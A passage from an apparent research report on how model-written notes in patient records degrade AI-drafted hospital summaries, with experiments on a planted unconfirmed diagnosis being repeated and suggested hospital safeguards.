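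The model-written summaries did more harm than the other text. When they made up half the record, the main model's accuracy rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 0.47 points lower than with copied snippets. When they made up a quarter, all seven models' hospital courses overlapped slightly less with the clinicians' own, but the effect was about half as large as the normal variation between two runs of the same model. Having a model reword copied notes made no difference, so the harm came from what the summaries contained or left out.

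A second experiment added one unconfirmed diagnosis to a note as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The model almost always still described the diagnosis as a possibility, and standard quality scores did not detectably change. A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and considered 14 of the added diagnoses unsupported. The model had repeated seven of these 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

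None of the three detection methods protects against this, because they all treat the record as true. If a clinician signs the invented patient's draft with S2 in it, the record will contain "aspirin 325 mg", and a checker may accept the same wrong dose at the next admission. Hospitals can reduce the risk by checking drafts before they enter the record, labelling model-written notes, and leaving those notes out of the evidence whenever the original entries are available.
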